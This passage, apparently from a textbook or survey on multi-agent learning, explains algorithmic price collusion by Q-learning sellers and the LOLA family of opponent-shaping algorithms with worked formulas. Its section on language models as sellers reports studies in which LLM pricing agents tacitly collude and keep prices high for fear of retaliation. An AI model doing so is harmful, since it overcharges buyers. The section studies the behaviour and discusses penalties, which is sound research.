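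The sellers use Q-learning. Each keeps a table with an estimate Q(s, a) of the long-run value of charging price a in situation s. The situation is the pair of prices from the previous period, so there are 15 × 15 = 225 situations and 3,375 entries. One period of memory is short, but it is enough to respond to a price cut. After a seller charges a in situation s, earns profit π and arrives in situation s′, it updates a single entry:

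Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [π + δ · max Q(s′, a′)]

The maximum is over all prices a′ available in the new situation. In the main experiment, the learning rate α is 0.15 and the discount factor δ is 0.95. Suppose the entry is 6.0, the profit is 0.32 and the best entry in the new situation is 6.4. The updated entry is 0.85 × 6.0 + 0.15 × (0.32 + 0.95 × 6.4) = 6.06. The other 3,374 entries do not change. Both sellers are therefore naive learners.

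In period t, a seller charges a random price with probability e^(−βt) and otherwise charges the price with the highest entry. With β at 4 × 10⁻⁶, that probability is still 67% after 100,000 periods but less than 2% after a million. The entries start at the discounted profit each price would earn against a rival that prices at random. A session ends when neither seller's preferred price has changed in any situation for 100,000 periods.

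Calvano and colleagues measure the result by where the average profit π̄ lies between the competitive profit πᴺ and the monopoly profit πᴹ:

Δ = (π̄ − πᴺ) / (πᴹ − πᴺ)

When both sellers ended on the same constant price, the most common one was 1.78. The demand formula gives each seller a profit of 0.3230 at that price, compared with 0.2230 at the competitive price and 0.3375 at the monopoly price. So Δ = 0.1000 / 0.1145, or about 87%. Δ is this high even though the price is only two thirds of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level, because profit changes little near its maximum.

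Δ averaged 85% across 1,000 sessions of the main experiment. It stayed between 70% and 90% across a wide range of learning and exploration rates, and was still 64% with three sellers and 56% with four. Prices were close to competitive when the sellers had no memory and so could not punish a price cut. They were also low when the sellers put little weight on future profits. At a discount factor of 0.35, Δ was 16%, and rounding to the price grid could account for about 12 points of that.

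### The forced price cut

High prices alone do not prove collusion, because the sellers may not have learned that undercutting is profitable. Calvano and colleagues therefore took pairs of sellers that had finished learning, forced one to cut its price for a single period, and then let both follow their learned policies.

When two sellers have settled at a price of 1.78, the most profitable one-period cut for either seller is to about 1.61, which raises its profit from 0.323 to 0.355. In the next period, the rival cuts its price to about 1.54. With both sellers near that price, each earns about 0.25, and prices usually take five to seven periods to climb back. On average, a cut reduced the seller's discounted profit by 3–4%, and more than 95% of cuts were unprofitable.

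Two details suggest punishment. The seller that made the cut keeps its own price low in the following period, although its rival's last price was still high. And after a small cut, both prices fall below the price the seller had cut to, which would be unexpected if prices were simply returning to their earlier level. The response differs from tit-for-tat, since the rival lowers its price by about 13% whether the cut was large or small.

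### Is there really a threat?

One weakness of this result is that the learning is slow. At a middling exploration rate, the sellers needed 850,000 periods on average, which would take 97 years if prices changed about once an hour, as they do at German petrol stations. Calvano and colleagues reply that profits start to rise long before learning ends, and that firms could train their programs in simulation first. But this training transfers poorly to new opponents. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained sellers that had not learned together, the profit index fell from 85% to about 20%, the same kind of cross-play failure as in the a-or-b game. With further learning, the new pairs recovered most of the loss in less than a tenth of the original time.

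Some algorithms learn faster. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) tested soft actor-critic, a method in which one neural network estimates values while another adjusts the price by following a gradient. These sellers reached an average profit index of about 30% in 50,000 periods, or nearly six years of hourly prices. Only 36% of forced price cuts were unprofitable, although the profitable ones typically gained just hundredths of a percent. Another gradient method, proximal policy optimisation, passed 80% in about 5,000 periods, but its sellers charged high prices whatever the rival did, so any competitor could exploit them by undercutting.

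High prices can also result from the details of the learning procedure. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes found them even among sellers that had no memory or maximized only current profit, so threats could not explain the prices. Their sellers began with table entries that were far too high and tried new prices only as disappointing results brought those entries down. Short-sighted sellers learned to price competitively when they instead updated every entry in each period, using economic knowledge to work out what other prices would have earned.

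Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues replied in *Algorithmic collusion* (2023), testing both kinds of exploration in a market for identical products that cost 1 and were worth 2 to buyers. Sellers without memory kept prices well above cost if they started with inflated value estimates, but random exploration brought prices down to about 1.07, the lowest available price above cost. Patient sellers with memory and random exploration still earned more than 80% of the monopoly profit. This counters the claim that all such high prices are mistakes, but only for certain settings. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition*, a 2024 paper on other pricing algorithms, cites work in which Q-learners that explore enough do not collude. It also finds no evidence that firms widely use Q-learning to set prices.

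The most thorough challenge to the evidence from forced price cuts comes from Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026). In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, they trained 1,024 pairs in the same market and found the same high prices and the same response to a cut. When they instead forced one seller to raise its price to the monopoly level, the rival's price fell in 960 pairs, just as it does after a cut. Epivent and Lambin had already observed this reaction. Calvano and colleagues call it puzzling but still regard the behaviour as genuine collusion, because a grim trigger, the textbook policy of answering any departure with low prices for ever, also punishes price increases.

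In 914 of the 1,024 pairs (89%), the two tables lead back to the same prices from all 225 situations, so prices recover after any disturbance, whatever its cause. Calvano and colleagues reported a similar figure, 92% of sessions, as a sign that the sellers reliably restart cooperation. The return to high prices fits both interpretations, so we can't use it to tell which is right.

Profits are more informative, because a threat that works should make every deviation unprofitable. A single-period price cut was unprofitable in 92% of the new pairs. But Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also calculated the best possible pricing plan against each rival's frozen table, and it earned 17.5% more on average than the learned policy. In five pairs trained until they met the original stopping rule, the gain was 10.4%. Calvano and colleagues had found that both sellers played best responses in about half of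 their sessions, at least in the situations that arose in normal play. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think that this check covered only one price change at a time, while a profitable plan may need several.

A real threat also failed to deter most of the sellers. Against a scripted grim-trigger rival that began by cooperating, 77% of them undercut it within four periods and set off permanently low prices. The learned response therefore deters a simple one-off cut but not a well-planned series of prices, and high prices survive partly because exploration fades before either seller tries such a plan. A real competitor would not have its rival's table, although it might be able to estimate the rival's responses from past prices. *Learning to Charge More*, a 2025 theoretical analysis of Q-learning firms, gives conditions under which they keep prices high without any punishment and others under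 which they learn a grim trigger.

### Why these learners do not settle on defection

Naive gradient learners usually end up defecting in the iterated prisoner's dilemma. Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, proved that Q-learners can escape from mutual defection in that game. In their proof, both players share one table, which at first favours defection in every situation. If the starting entries are suitably optimistic, play goes through three stages:

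1. The players keep defecting, and the entry for defecting after mutual defection sinks towards its true, low value. The entry for cooperating there started higher and has not changed, so it eventually becomes the larger of the two, and both players cooperate.
2. After mutual cooperation, the table still favours defection, so the players alternate between cooperating together and defecting together. This lowers the entry for defecting after mutual cooperation until it falls below the entry for cooperating.
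3. Both players now cooperate after mutual cooperation, and their rewards confirm the choice.

The resulting policy is called Pavlov, or win-stay, lose-shift. It cooperates if both players made the same move in the last round and defects otherwise. Cooperation requires rare exploration. In the experiments, the players did not cooperate when they chose the less favoured action 20% of the time.

A gradient learner has no untested table entries to return to. Against a co-player that still moves more or less at random, defection brings no retaliation, so both learners gradually come to defect, and then neither gains by cooperating alone. Q-learners have the same incentive at the start, and Bertrand and colleagues show that constant defection is the only stable policy while play is random. But the values Q-learners learned from a random co-player, who cooperates half the time, look attractive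 once both players defect. Because the players share a table, they also switch to cooperation at the same moment, so neither has to cooperate alone.

| | Q-learning sellers | Q-learners in the prisoner's dilemma | Naive gradient learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rule | update one stored value at a time | update one stored value at a time | shift action probabilities slightly |
| Exploration | random prices, fading to almost none | none or rare | randomness in the policy itself |
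| Starting values | profits against a random rival | optimistic | no stored action values |
| Usual result | high prices | Pavlov | mutual defection |

The sellers' starting values are optimistic in a similar way, because random prices are on average above the competitive level. But each seller has its own table, so the proof does not apply to them. In simulations of the prisoner's dilemma with separate tables, players still mostly follow the Pavlov strategy.

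Payoffs also matter. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs used earlier, a player who defects once against Pavlov gets 0 and then −2, instead of −1 twice. Defecting is therefore better than cooperating at any discount factor below 1, so mutual Pavlov is not an equilibrium. The proof requires a weaker temptation to defect. The learning rule can't be the whole explanation either, since Frick's sellers follow gradients and still keep prices above the competitive level.

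### Petrol stations

The best field evidence comes from Germany, where pricing software became widely available to petrol stations in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, did not know which stations had adopted it, so they looked for sudden changes in how each station set its prices. Most of these changes occurred around the time the software arrived. A station might adopt the software because its local market is already changing, which would distort a simple comparison, so they used adoption by the station's headquarters to predict adoption by the station.

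Margins rose only at stations that had competitors. According to a summary of a talk by co-author Daniel Ershov, published by MSI (2024), margins in markets of two or three stations rose by 30% if all of them adopted the software. Frick adds that adoption by one station alone made no significant difference, and that the increase took a couple of years. The pattern suggests that the programs interacted, because software that merely helped stations judge demand should also have raised margins at stations without competitors. It doesn't show whether the programs learned to punish price cuts. The 2023 reply by Calvano and colleagues notes that field studies of this kind usually cannot identify the mechanism behind high prices.

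### Language models as sellers

A language model can set prices in a market without long training there. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had such models set prices in the market that Calvano and colleagues had used. They instructed each model to maximise long-term profit and did not mention collusion or retaliation. Each model received past prices and its own sales figures, but was not told the demand formula or that its rival was a program. The models could communicate only through prices.

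Pairs of models quickly reached prices well above the competitive level, and the wording of their instructions affected how high the prices went. Prices were high both when the instructions repeated that long-term profit was the goal and when they mentioned that a lower price could increase sales, but the first wording brought profits close to the monopoly level. In an August 2026 update of the paper, the results also held with GPT-5.2, a newer though no longer current model, and when the sellers used different algorithms.

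Because the models wrote out their reasoning, Fish and colleagues could run a test that is impossible with a table of numbers. They returned a session to an earlier point, replaced a model's reasoning with a passage about avoiding price wars, and let the session continue. The model then set substantially higher prices. Only the reasoning differed, so this is fairly direct evidence that concern about retaliation helps keep prices up. The models also responded to a rival's low price by pricing low themselves, an effect that faded over several periods.

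Sellers may also use the same model. Cao and Hu (2026), in *LLM Collusion*, analyse a market in which two sellers delegate their pricing to one pre-trained model, so any bias in the model affects both. Regulators would find it hard to screen instructions as innocuous as those in the experiments, but they could still penalise the outcome. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) points out that damages, unlike a fixed fine, grow with the size and duration of the overcharge.

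## LOLA: learning that anticipates the other agent's learning

The sellers in the pricing experiments learned to answer price cuts with low prices, but neither calculated how its answers would affect what the other learned. LOLA, short for Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness, builds this calculation into the learning rule. Foerster and colleagues developed it at OpenAI and the University of Oxford, and OpenAI's *Learning to model other minds* (2017) stresses that the resulting strategies are collaborative even though the agents remain self-interested. Like a naive learner, a LOLA agent tries to increase only its own reward, but it aims for the reward it will get after its co-player has taken a learning step.

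### From the naive update to the LOLA update

A naive learner tries to raise V¹(θ¹, θ²), although by the next encounter the co-player's own learning will have changed θ² by some amount Δθ². A LOLA agent instead tries to raise V¹(θ¹, θ² + Δθ²). It assumes that the co-player is a naive learner with step size η, so that

Δθ² = η · ∇₂V²(θ¹, θ²)

∇₁ and ∇₂ are the gradients with respect to agent 1's and agent 2's parameters. The formula for agent 2's step contains θ¹ because what agent 2 learns depends on how agent 1 behaves. Agent 1 can therefore change this step by changing its own policy.

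If the step is small, a first-order expansion is accurate enough:

V¹(θ¹, θ² + Δθ²) ≈ V¹(θ¹, θ²) + (Δθ²)ᵀ ∇₂V¹(θ¹, θ²)

The second term is the gain or loss that agent 2's learning step brings to agent 1. Inserting the formula for Δθ² and differentiating with respect to θ¹ gives the LOLA update:

θ¹ ← θ¹ + δ · ∇₁V¹ + δη · (∇₂V¹)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V²

Without the last term, this is the naive update. The last term is a product of two factors:

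- ∇₂V¹ contains one entry for each of agent 2's numbers, and the entry is the amount agent 1 would gain if that number rose slightly. It describes how agent 1 would like agent 2 to change.
- ∇₁∇₂V² is a table of second derivatives, with an entry for every pair of numbers, one from each agent. The entry measures how much a change in agent 1's number alters agent 2's incentive to raise its own.

Their product measures how much changing each of agent 1's parameters would steer agent 2's next step in agent 1's favour. This influence counts for more when agent 2's learning rate, η, is larger.

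The differentiation also produces another term, because ∇₂V¹ depends on θ¹. Foerster and colleagues leave this term out, while *COLA* (Willi, Letcher and colleagues, 2022) gives the full version. The omitted term adapts agent 1's policy to agent 2's next update, treating that update as fixed. LookAhead, an older algorithm, makes only this adjustment, and *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Zhao, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) reports that it leads to unconditional defection. To achieve cooperation, an agent therefore has to account for its own influence on the co-player's next step as well as predict that step.

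### How the extra term leads to tit-for-tat

With the standard payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma, a player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives the other player 2. Each player starts from −2, so if both cooperate, both end up with −1. *Adaptive dynamics of memory-one strategies in the repeated donation game* points out that with payoffs like these, the players' overall scores depend only on how often each cooperates, not on when.

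Suppose agent 1 cooperates with probability p after agent 2 has cooperated and with probability q after agent 2 has defected. If agent 2 cooperates in some round, it pays 1 point, and agent 1 becomes more likely to cooperate in the next round by p − q. Agent 1's cooperation is worth 2 points to agent 2, discounted by 0.96 because it comes a round later. Cooperation therefore pays for agent 2 if

2 × 0.96 × (p − q) > 1

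or if p − q is greater than about 0.52. Tit-for-tat has a gap of 1 and meets this condition easily. The gap is 0 for an agent that always defects, and also for one that always cooperates, so neither gives its co-player any reason to cooperate. Pal, Hilbe and Glynatsi (2024), in *The co-evolution of direct, indirect and generalized reciprocity*, derive the same limit in a more general model. In their terms, a player that always repays cooperation can forgive up to 48% of defections here before mutual cooperation stops being an equilibrium.

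To see what the two learning rules do with p and q, let agent 2 cooperate with probability y in every round, whatever has happened before. Leaving aside the opening move, the average returns per round, counted from −2, are

V¹ = 2y − 0.96 · [q + (p − q)y]

V² = 2 × 0.96 · [q + (p − q)y] − y

Let p, q and y all start at ½. Raising either p or q lowers V¹ at a rate of 0.48, because agent 1 loses reward when it cooperates. A naive learner therefore lowers both, and the gap between them stays near zero. Agent 2 then has no reason to cooperate, so both agents drift towards defection.

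The LOLA term multiplies two factors. The first is agent 1's gain from each unit increase in y, which is 2 points. The second is the change in agent 2's incentive to raise y for each unit increase in p or q. That incentive is 1.92(p − q) − 1, so it rises by 1.92 for each unit of p and falls by 1.92 for each unit of q. The product is 3.84 for p and −3.84 for q.

| | Naive gradient | LOLA term | Total if η = 0.5 |
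|---|---|---|---|
| p (cooperate after cooperation) | −0.48 | +3.84η | +1.44 |
| q (cooperate after defection) | −0.48 | −3.84η | −2.40 |

As long as η is above 0.125, p rises while q falls, which moves agent 1 towards tit-for-tat. Once the gap between them passes 0.52, agent 2's incentive changes sign, so it learns to cooperate even if it is a naive learner. The term that Foerster and colleagues leave out would push p and q in the same directions here, but only a quarter as strongly. Zhao and colleagues observed this pattern in the full game with five probabilities per player. When the starting policies were nearly random and η was large enough, LOLA always moved towards a policy of cooperating only if the co-player had just cooperated.

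### Results in the iterated games

The calculation above assumes that agent 1 knows both return functions exactly. In most games it has to estimate the gradients from sampled episodes, and LOLA also needs an estimate of the second derivatives. Foerster and colleagues derived one:

∇₁∇₂V² = E [ Σₜ γᵗ r²ₜ · (Σ ∇₁ log π¹) (Σ ∇₂ log π²)ᵀ ]

In this formula, r²ₜ is agent 2's reward at step t, π¹ and π² are the probabilities of the actions the agents chose, and the inner sums run over all actions up to step t. The formula therefore credits each reward to combinations of earlier actions by both agents. The estimate is right on average but noisy.

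They trained pairs of naive learners and pairs of LOLA agents, 50 times each, in the iterated prisoner's dilemma and in repeated matching pennies.

| | Tit-for-tat | Return per round | 50/50 equilibrium in matching pennies | Standard deviation of return in matching pennies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive, exact gradients | 20.8% | −1.98 | 0% | 0.37 |
| LOLA, exact gradients | 81.0% | −1.06 | 98.8% | 0.02 |
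| Naive, sampled episodes | 20.0% | −1.98 | 13.2% | 0.19 |
| LOLA, sampled episodes | 66.4% | −1.17 | 93.2% | 0.06 |

Foerster and colleagues describe the 20.8% for naive learners as the probability that the agents play tit-for-tat. It cannot be the share of runs that ended in cooperation, because if a fifth of the runs had cooperated, the average return would have been about −1.8. It was −1.98, almost exactly the payoff of mutual defection. The returns are easier to interpret. LOLA's −1.06 is close to the −1 of full cooperation and better than a mixture of 81% cooperation and 19% defection would give, so some of the play that didn't count as tit-for-tat must also have been cooperative.

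LOLA also helps in matching pennies, where players cannot gain by cooperating. A LOLA agent anticipates that its co-player would learn to exploit predictable play, so it has less reason than a naive learner to leave the 50/50 equilibrium for an immediate gain.

Foerster and colleagues also ran a tournament in which LOLA and four older learning methods played each other for 1,000 episodes of 200 rounds. Two were forms of Q-learning, and two adjusted their policies gradually, one of them at a speed that depended on whether it was winning. LOLA had the highest average return in the prisoner's dilemma and ranked near the middle in matching pennies. None of the older methods was designed to shape its opponents, so the tournament shows that LOLA can shape simpler learners but does not test it against agents that try to shape it.

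### The Coin Game

Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA with neural networks in the Coin Game, which Lerer and Peysakhovich had introduced in 2017. A red and a blue player move around a small grid that always contains one coin, either red or blue. A player gets 1 point for stepping onto any coin, but if the coin has the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. After each pickup, a new coin appears elsewhere.

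Each player has an incentive to take every coin, because each is worth a point. But if both players do this, half of the coins each takes belong to the other, and both average zero. They do better if each takes only its own coins. This makes the game a sequential social dilemma.

Naive learners picked up coins of both colours indiscriminately, so about 50% of the coins they collected were their own colour. With LOLA, the share was about 80%, but these agents had access to each other's network weights, which a real competitor would be unlikely to share. In another version, each agent estimated the other's policy by fitting a network to the actions it had observed. The share then fell to about 60%, so most of the improvement over naive learners disappeared.

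Later work casts doubt on even the stronger result. Zhao and colleagues report that the published results cannot be reproduced because the original program contained bugs, one of which gave the coin to the red player whenever both players reached it together. In their corrected game, LOLA agents quickly learned to always defect. Their experiment also differed from the original in using a newer way of estimating the derivatives, shorter episodes and a larger network.

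They found a similar weakness in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, where such bugs play no role. The table gives the average probability of cooperating after 20 runs, with payoffs equivalent to the standard ones. As before, CD means the agent cooperated and its co-player defected.

| Learner | Opening | after CC | after CD | after DC | after DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive, five numbers | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
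| LOLA, five numbers | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| LOLA, neural network | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.06 | 0.35 | 0.03 |

LOLA learned perfect tit-for-tat when its policy consisted of five separate numbers, which confirms the original result. When a small neural network produced the same five probabilities, LOLA often ended in defection. The reason is that LOLA's gradients depend on how a policy is written down as well as on what it does. Two networks that behave identically but have different weights can receive very different updates. This is a particular problem for an agent that has to estimate its co-player's policy, because observation can reveal the co-player's behaviour but not its weights. (Several of LOLA's successors try to remove this dependence.)

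### LOLA against other learners

If LOLA can influence a naive learner, a more sophisticated learner might be able to influence LOLA. Foerster and colleagues tested this with second-order LOLA, which assumes that the other player is an ordinary LOLA agent and differentiates through that agent's update. The table gives the average returns per round in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, with the row player's return listed first.

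| | Naive | LOLA | Second-order LOLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | −1.99, −1.99 | −1.54, −1.28 | −1.46, −1.46 |
| LOLA | −1.28, −1.54 | −1.04, −1.04 | −1.14, −1.17 |

An agent choosing between naive learning and LOLA does better with LOLA against either type of co-player. It gets −1.28 instead of −1.99 against a naive learner, and −1.04 instead of −1.54 against a LOLA agent. A naive learner also does better against a LOLA agent than against another naive learner, but it gains less than the LOLA agent does. Switching from LOLA to second-order LOLA against a LOLA agent lowers the return from −1.04 to −1.17. If these are the only three learning rules available, neither agent in a pair of LOLA agents has a reason to switch.

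This evidence is limited to one game, one step size and gradient-based learning rules. Foerster and colleagues acknowledge that searching a wider range of strategies might reveal a way to exploit LOLA. Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, found one by training an agent to steer its co-player over many updates. Their agent averaged −0.73 against LOLA, while LOLA got −2.09, less than it would have got by always defecting. Their results for LOLA against a naive learner, −1.30 and −1.52, closely match those in the original table.

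LOLA can also do badly against itself. In the Chicken Game, two drivers head towards each other. A driver who goes straight gains 1 point if the other swerves, but both lose 100 if neither swerves. LOLA agents learned to go straight, which worked well against naive learners. When two LOLA agents played each other, they averaged −85.96 points, because each assumed that the other was a naive learner that would give way.

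### When agents learn different standards of fairness

All the social dilemmas so far have one obvious cooperative outcome. In the prisoner's dilemma, it is for both players to cooperate in every round, and in the Coin Game, it is for both to take only their own coins. Many real conflicts are bargaining problems, in which several outcomes would benefit everyone but the parties disagree about which is best. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) argue in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* that learning methods such as LOLA can fail in these games even though they cooperate well in training. Their simplest example is an uneven version of the concert game.

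| | Bach | Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| Bach | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Stravinsky | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Going to Bach gives the higher total, 5 points instead of 4. Going to Stravinsky is better for the player who is worse off, who gets 2 points instead of 1. A third standard, maximising the product of the two players' gains, favours tossing a coin that both can see. The expected payoffs are then 3 and 1.5, and their product is 4.5, compared with 4 for either concert. All three standards are impartial because they do not depend on which player is which. If two developers train their agents by different standards, each agent can be fair by its own standard, but the two may still always choose different concerts. Stastny and colleagues call this normative disagreement.

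LOLA has no explicit standard of fairness, but a training run can settle on one by chance. In the repeated concert game, different runs reached different outcomes, and each worked well for the two agents that had trained together. When the researchers paired agents from different runs, many pairs failed to coordinate, although agents from different runs of the prisoner's dilemma cooperated without difficulty. Greed and fear can't explain the failure, because nobody can gain by defecting in the concert game. The agents face the same problem as in the a-or-b game, except that they also care which outcome they settle on.

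Stastny and colleagues then made the disagreement explicit, using a form of tit-for-tat for complex games. Their agent learns one policy that maximises a chosen standard of fairness and another that punishes the co-player, and switches to punishment when it detects defection. They trained some agents to maximise the total return and others to maximise the total return minus a penalty for inequality.

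The agents played an uneven version of the Coin Game with two coins on the grid. Both players must step onto the cooperation coin together to collect it, which gives the highest total reward but benefits one player more. Only the player whose colour matches the disagreement coin can collect it, so under a standard based on equality, the disadvantaged player may sometimes take it.

A score of 1 means a pair did as well as possible by at least one of the two standards, and 0 means that cooperation failed completely. The last row and column are for agents that accept either standard.

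| Player 1's standard | Player 2: total | Player 2: equality | Player 2: either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Equality | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Either | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Cooperation almost completely collapsed when player 1's standard was the total and player 2's was equality. With the standards reversed, the score was 0.92. This is probably because each player's standard favoured that player in the first case, while in the second each was willing to accept what the other wanted. In this game, agents sometimes mistook a different standard for defection and punished it. Two agents that both do this can punish each other indefinitely, even though neither set out to exploit the other.

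The proposed remedy is the flexible agent in the last row and column. It has a list of acceptable standards and starts with one. If its co-player seems to be following another standard on the list, it picks again from the list. It punishes only behaviour that fits none of the standards. Making only player 2 flexible raised the worst score from 0.12 to 0.69, and making only player 1 flexible raised it to 0.91. In the concert game, coordination failed only if the two agents' lists had no standard in common.

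However, a flexible agent that meets an agent with only one standard will end up following that standard, even if it prefers another. Developers who expect to face flexible agents therefore have a reason to build stubborn ones, but two stubborn agents with different standards fail to cooperate. Stastny and colleagues derive a bound showing that an agent that insists on its own standard against a stubborn co-player can do no better than it would by giving in.

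The evidence that LOLA has this problem comes mainly from the concert game. In the uneven Coin Game, nearly all LOLA runs favoured equality, and the researchers labelled the runs slightly closer to the highest total reward as following the other standard. Mixing the two groups made little difference. The researchers also discarded runs in which neither agent had learned to collect coins properly. The proposed remedy is also limited because people have to write the list of standards in advance and each agent has to know the other's rewards, whereas real negotiators often have good reason to hide what they want.

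## Advantage Alignment and the other successors to LOLA

LOLA has three faults that later methods try to repair:

- It assumes that the co-player is a naive learner, even if the co-player is another LOLA agent.
- Its updates depend on how a policy is written down.
- It needs second derivatives, which are noisy to estimate and expensive to compute. As Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, point out, LOLA's cost grows with the square of the number of parameters, which makes it impractical for language models.

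### Two LOLA agents in the Tandem game

The Tandem game of Letcher and colleagues isolates the false assumption about the co-player. Each player chooses one number, x or y, and tries to make its own loss as small as possible:

L¹ = (x + y)² − 2x

L² = (x + y)² − 2y

The players are like two factories on one river. Each gains 2 for every unit it produces and suffers damage equal to the square of their total output, x + y. Naive learners stop when 2(x + y) − 2 = 0, at a total of 1. If they share that total equally, each has a loss of 0. Equally sharing a total of ½ would lower each player's loss to −0.25.

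A LOLA agent with a look-ahead rate of 0.1 (the step size it assumes for its co-player) adds a shaping term, and stops when

2(x + y) − 2 − 0.4(x + y) = 0

The total is then 1.25, and each agent loses 1.25² − 1.25, or about 0.31. (This is the original LOLA update. Without its approximations, the total is 1.31 and the loss 0.41.)

The shaping term makes each LOLA agent raise its number, because a naive co-player would respond by lowering its own. Against a naive learner, the total settles near 1.11 while the LOLA agent's number, x, keeps rising and the learner's number, y, keeps falling, so the LOLA agent's loss falls without limit. But when both agents use LOLA, both raise their numbers and neither responds by lowering its own, which Willi and colleagues call "arrogant" behaviour.

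### SOS, COLA and POLA

Stable Opponent Shaping (SOS) prevents agents from drifting away from a stable equilibrium in this way. Aghajohari, Duque and colleagues (2024) describe it in *LOQA* as a mixture of LOLA and LookAhead, the older method that predicts the co-player's next step without trying to influence it. In the Tandem game, LookAhead's update is the naive one multiplied by 0.8, so it stops at a total of 1. SOS has been proven to converge to stable equilibria, but it does so by weakening the shaping term, and it still treats the co-player as naive. It also takes about as much computation as LOLA.

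COLA, or Consistent LOLA, corrects LOLA's assumption about how the co-player learns. Using ever higher orders of LOLA, where each order assumes that the co-player uses the order below, does not always correct it, because the sequence of orders may not converge. Willi and colleagues measured the mismatch between what each order assumes the co-player does and what the co-player actually does. In the Tandem game with a look-ahead rate of 1, this mismatch rises from 128 for ordinary LOLA to 131,072 for the sixth order. COLA instead trains two neural networks, which take both players' parameters and output their updates, until each update is the right response to the other. This reduced the mismatch almost to zero, and it requires no derivatives beyond the second.

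COLA requires an extra round of training and full access to the co-player's parameters and payoffs. It also does not find tit-for-tat in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, although its total payoff there is close to the best possible. Correct assumptions do not fully solve the Tandem problem either. At a look-ahead rate of 0.1, the higher orders converge, but agents that follow the limit stop at a total of about 1.17, with a loss of 0.20 each. Willi and colleagues proved that, in general, consistent agents can still leave a stable equilibrium, contrary to earlier suspicions.

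POLA, introduced by Zhao and colleagues, removes LOLA's dependence on how a policy is parameterised. Each update raises the agent's return while keeping its new action probabilities close to the old ones, so two networks that behave alike receive similar updates even if their weights differ. With POLA, neural network agents can learn to cooperate in the Coin Game. However, each update requires many smaller optimisation steps, and training took eight hours on one GPU even on a 3×3 grid.

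### LOQA: shaping through action values

Aghajohari and colleagues avoid simulating the co-player's learning altogether. Their method, LOQA, assumes that the co-player has an estimate Q² of the long-run value of each action and chooses better actions more often:

π²(b) = exp Q²(b) / Σ exp Q²(b′)

The sum runs over all the co-player's actions b′. These values depend on how agent 1 will respond, so agent 1 can change them. In the simplified prisoner's dilemma used to explain LOLA, agent 1 cooperates with probability p after cooperation and q after defection. Cooperating is then worth 1.92(p − q) − 1 more to the co-player than defecting. If agent 1 ignores the co-player's moves, the difference is −1 and the formula predicts that the co-player will cooperate 27% of the time. If agent 1 plays tit-for-tat, the difference is 0.92 and it predicts 72%.

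LOQA adds the following term to agent 1's usual policy gradient:

A¹ · ∇₁ log π²(b)

A¹ is agent 1's advantage, meaning how much better its outcome was than its average in that situation. If the co-player's action b was good for agent 1, the term changes agent 1's policy so that b becomes more valuable to the co-player, and therefore more likely. The method needs only first derivatives, which it estimates from the same episodes as the ordinary gradient.

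On the 3×3 Coin Game, LOQA reached an average reward of 0.30 against itself after two hours of training, versus 0.35 for two agents that always cooperate. Against an agent that always defects, it got −0.05. The researchers then tested larger grids, where retaliating takes more steps and random play rarely discovers it. To pass, agents had to do well against each other without losing much to an agent that always defects, with returns scaled for distance. Every LOQA run passed on grids up to 6×6, and two of three passed at 7×7. No POLA run passed on any grid larger than 3×3.

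LOQA cannot shape a co-player whose actions do not follow such values. It also requires a finite set of actions, because the sum in the formula becomes intractable when actions are continuous.

### The Advantage Alignment formula

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, simplify LOQA until all that remains is a change to one number in the ordinary policy gradient. The derivation has three steps:

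1. Ignore the denominator in the formula for π². The log-probability of the co-player's action is then just its value Q², multiplied by a constant β that measures how strongly the co-player favours better actions.
2. Work out how agent 1 can change Q². The co-player's value depends on agent 1's later actions, so the gradient weights each of these by the co-player's advantage A² at that moment.
3. Collect all the terms that involve the same action of agent 1.

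The result replaces agent 1's advantage at time t with

A*ₜ = A¹ₜ + βγ · (Σ γᵗ⁻ᵏ A¹ₖ) · A²ₜ

where the sum runs over all earlier times k. The first term is the agent's own present advantage, as in ordinary learning. The second multiplies its accumulated past advantage by the co-player's present advantage. If the interaction has gone well for the agent so far, actions that help the co-player gain weight. If it has gone badly, actions that hurt the co-player do.

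Take the second round of a prisoner's dilemma between two players who move at random. With the standard payoffs, their average is −1.5, so a player who got −1 in the first round has a past advantage of +0.5. Cooperating in the second round costs the agent 0.5 relative to its own average and gives the co-player 1. The table shows the weight on cooperating for γ = 0.9 and β = 2. (As before, CD means that the agent cooperated and its co-player defected.)

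| First round | Past advantage | Own present advantage | Alignment term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | +0.5 | −0.5 | +0.81 | +0.31 |
| CD | −1.5 | −0.5 | −2.43 | −2.93 |
| DC | +1.5 | −0.5 | +2.43 | +1.93 |
| DD | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.81 | −1.31 |

In the first row, cooperation gains 2 × 0.9 × (0.9 × 0.5) × 1 = 0.81, which outweighs the loss of 0.5. In the second row, the agent retaliates because its past advantage is negative, so helping the co-player counts against an action. Cooperation becomes more likely exactly when the co-player cooperated in the previous round, so the agent moves towards tit-for-tat. If the weight β is below about 1.23, the total in the first row is negative and the agent learns to defect after mutual cooperation.

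Duque and colleagues observed policies close to tit-for-tat in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, using neural networks that saw the whole history of play.

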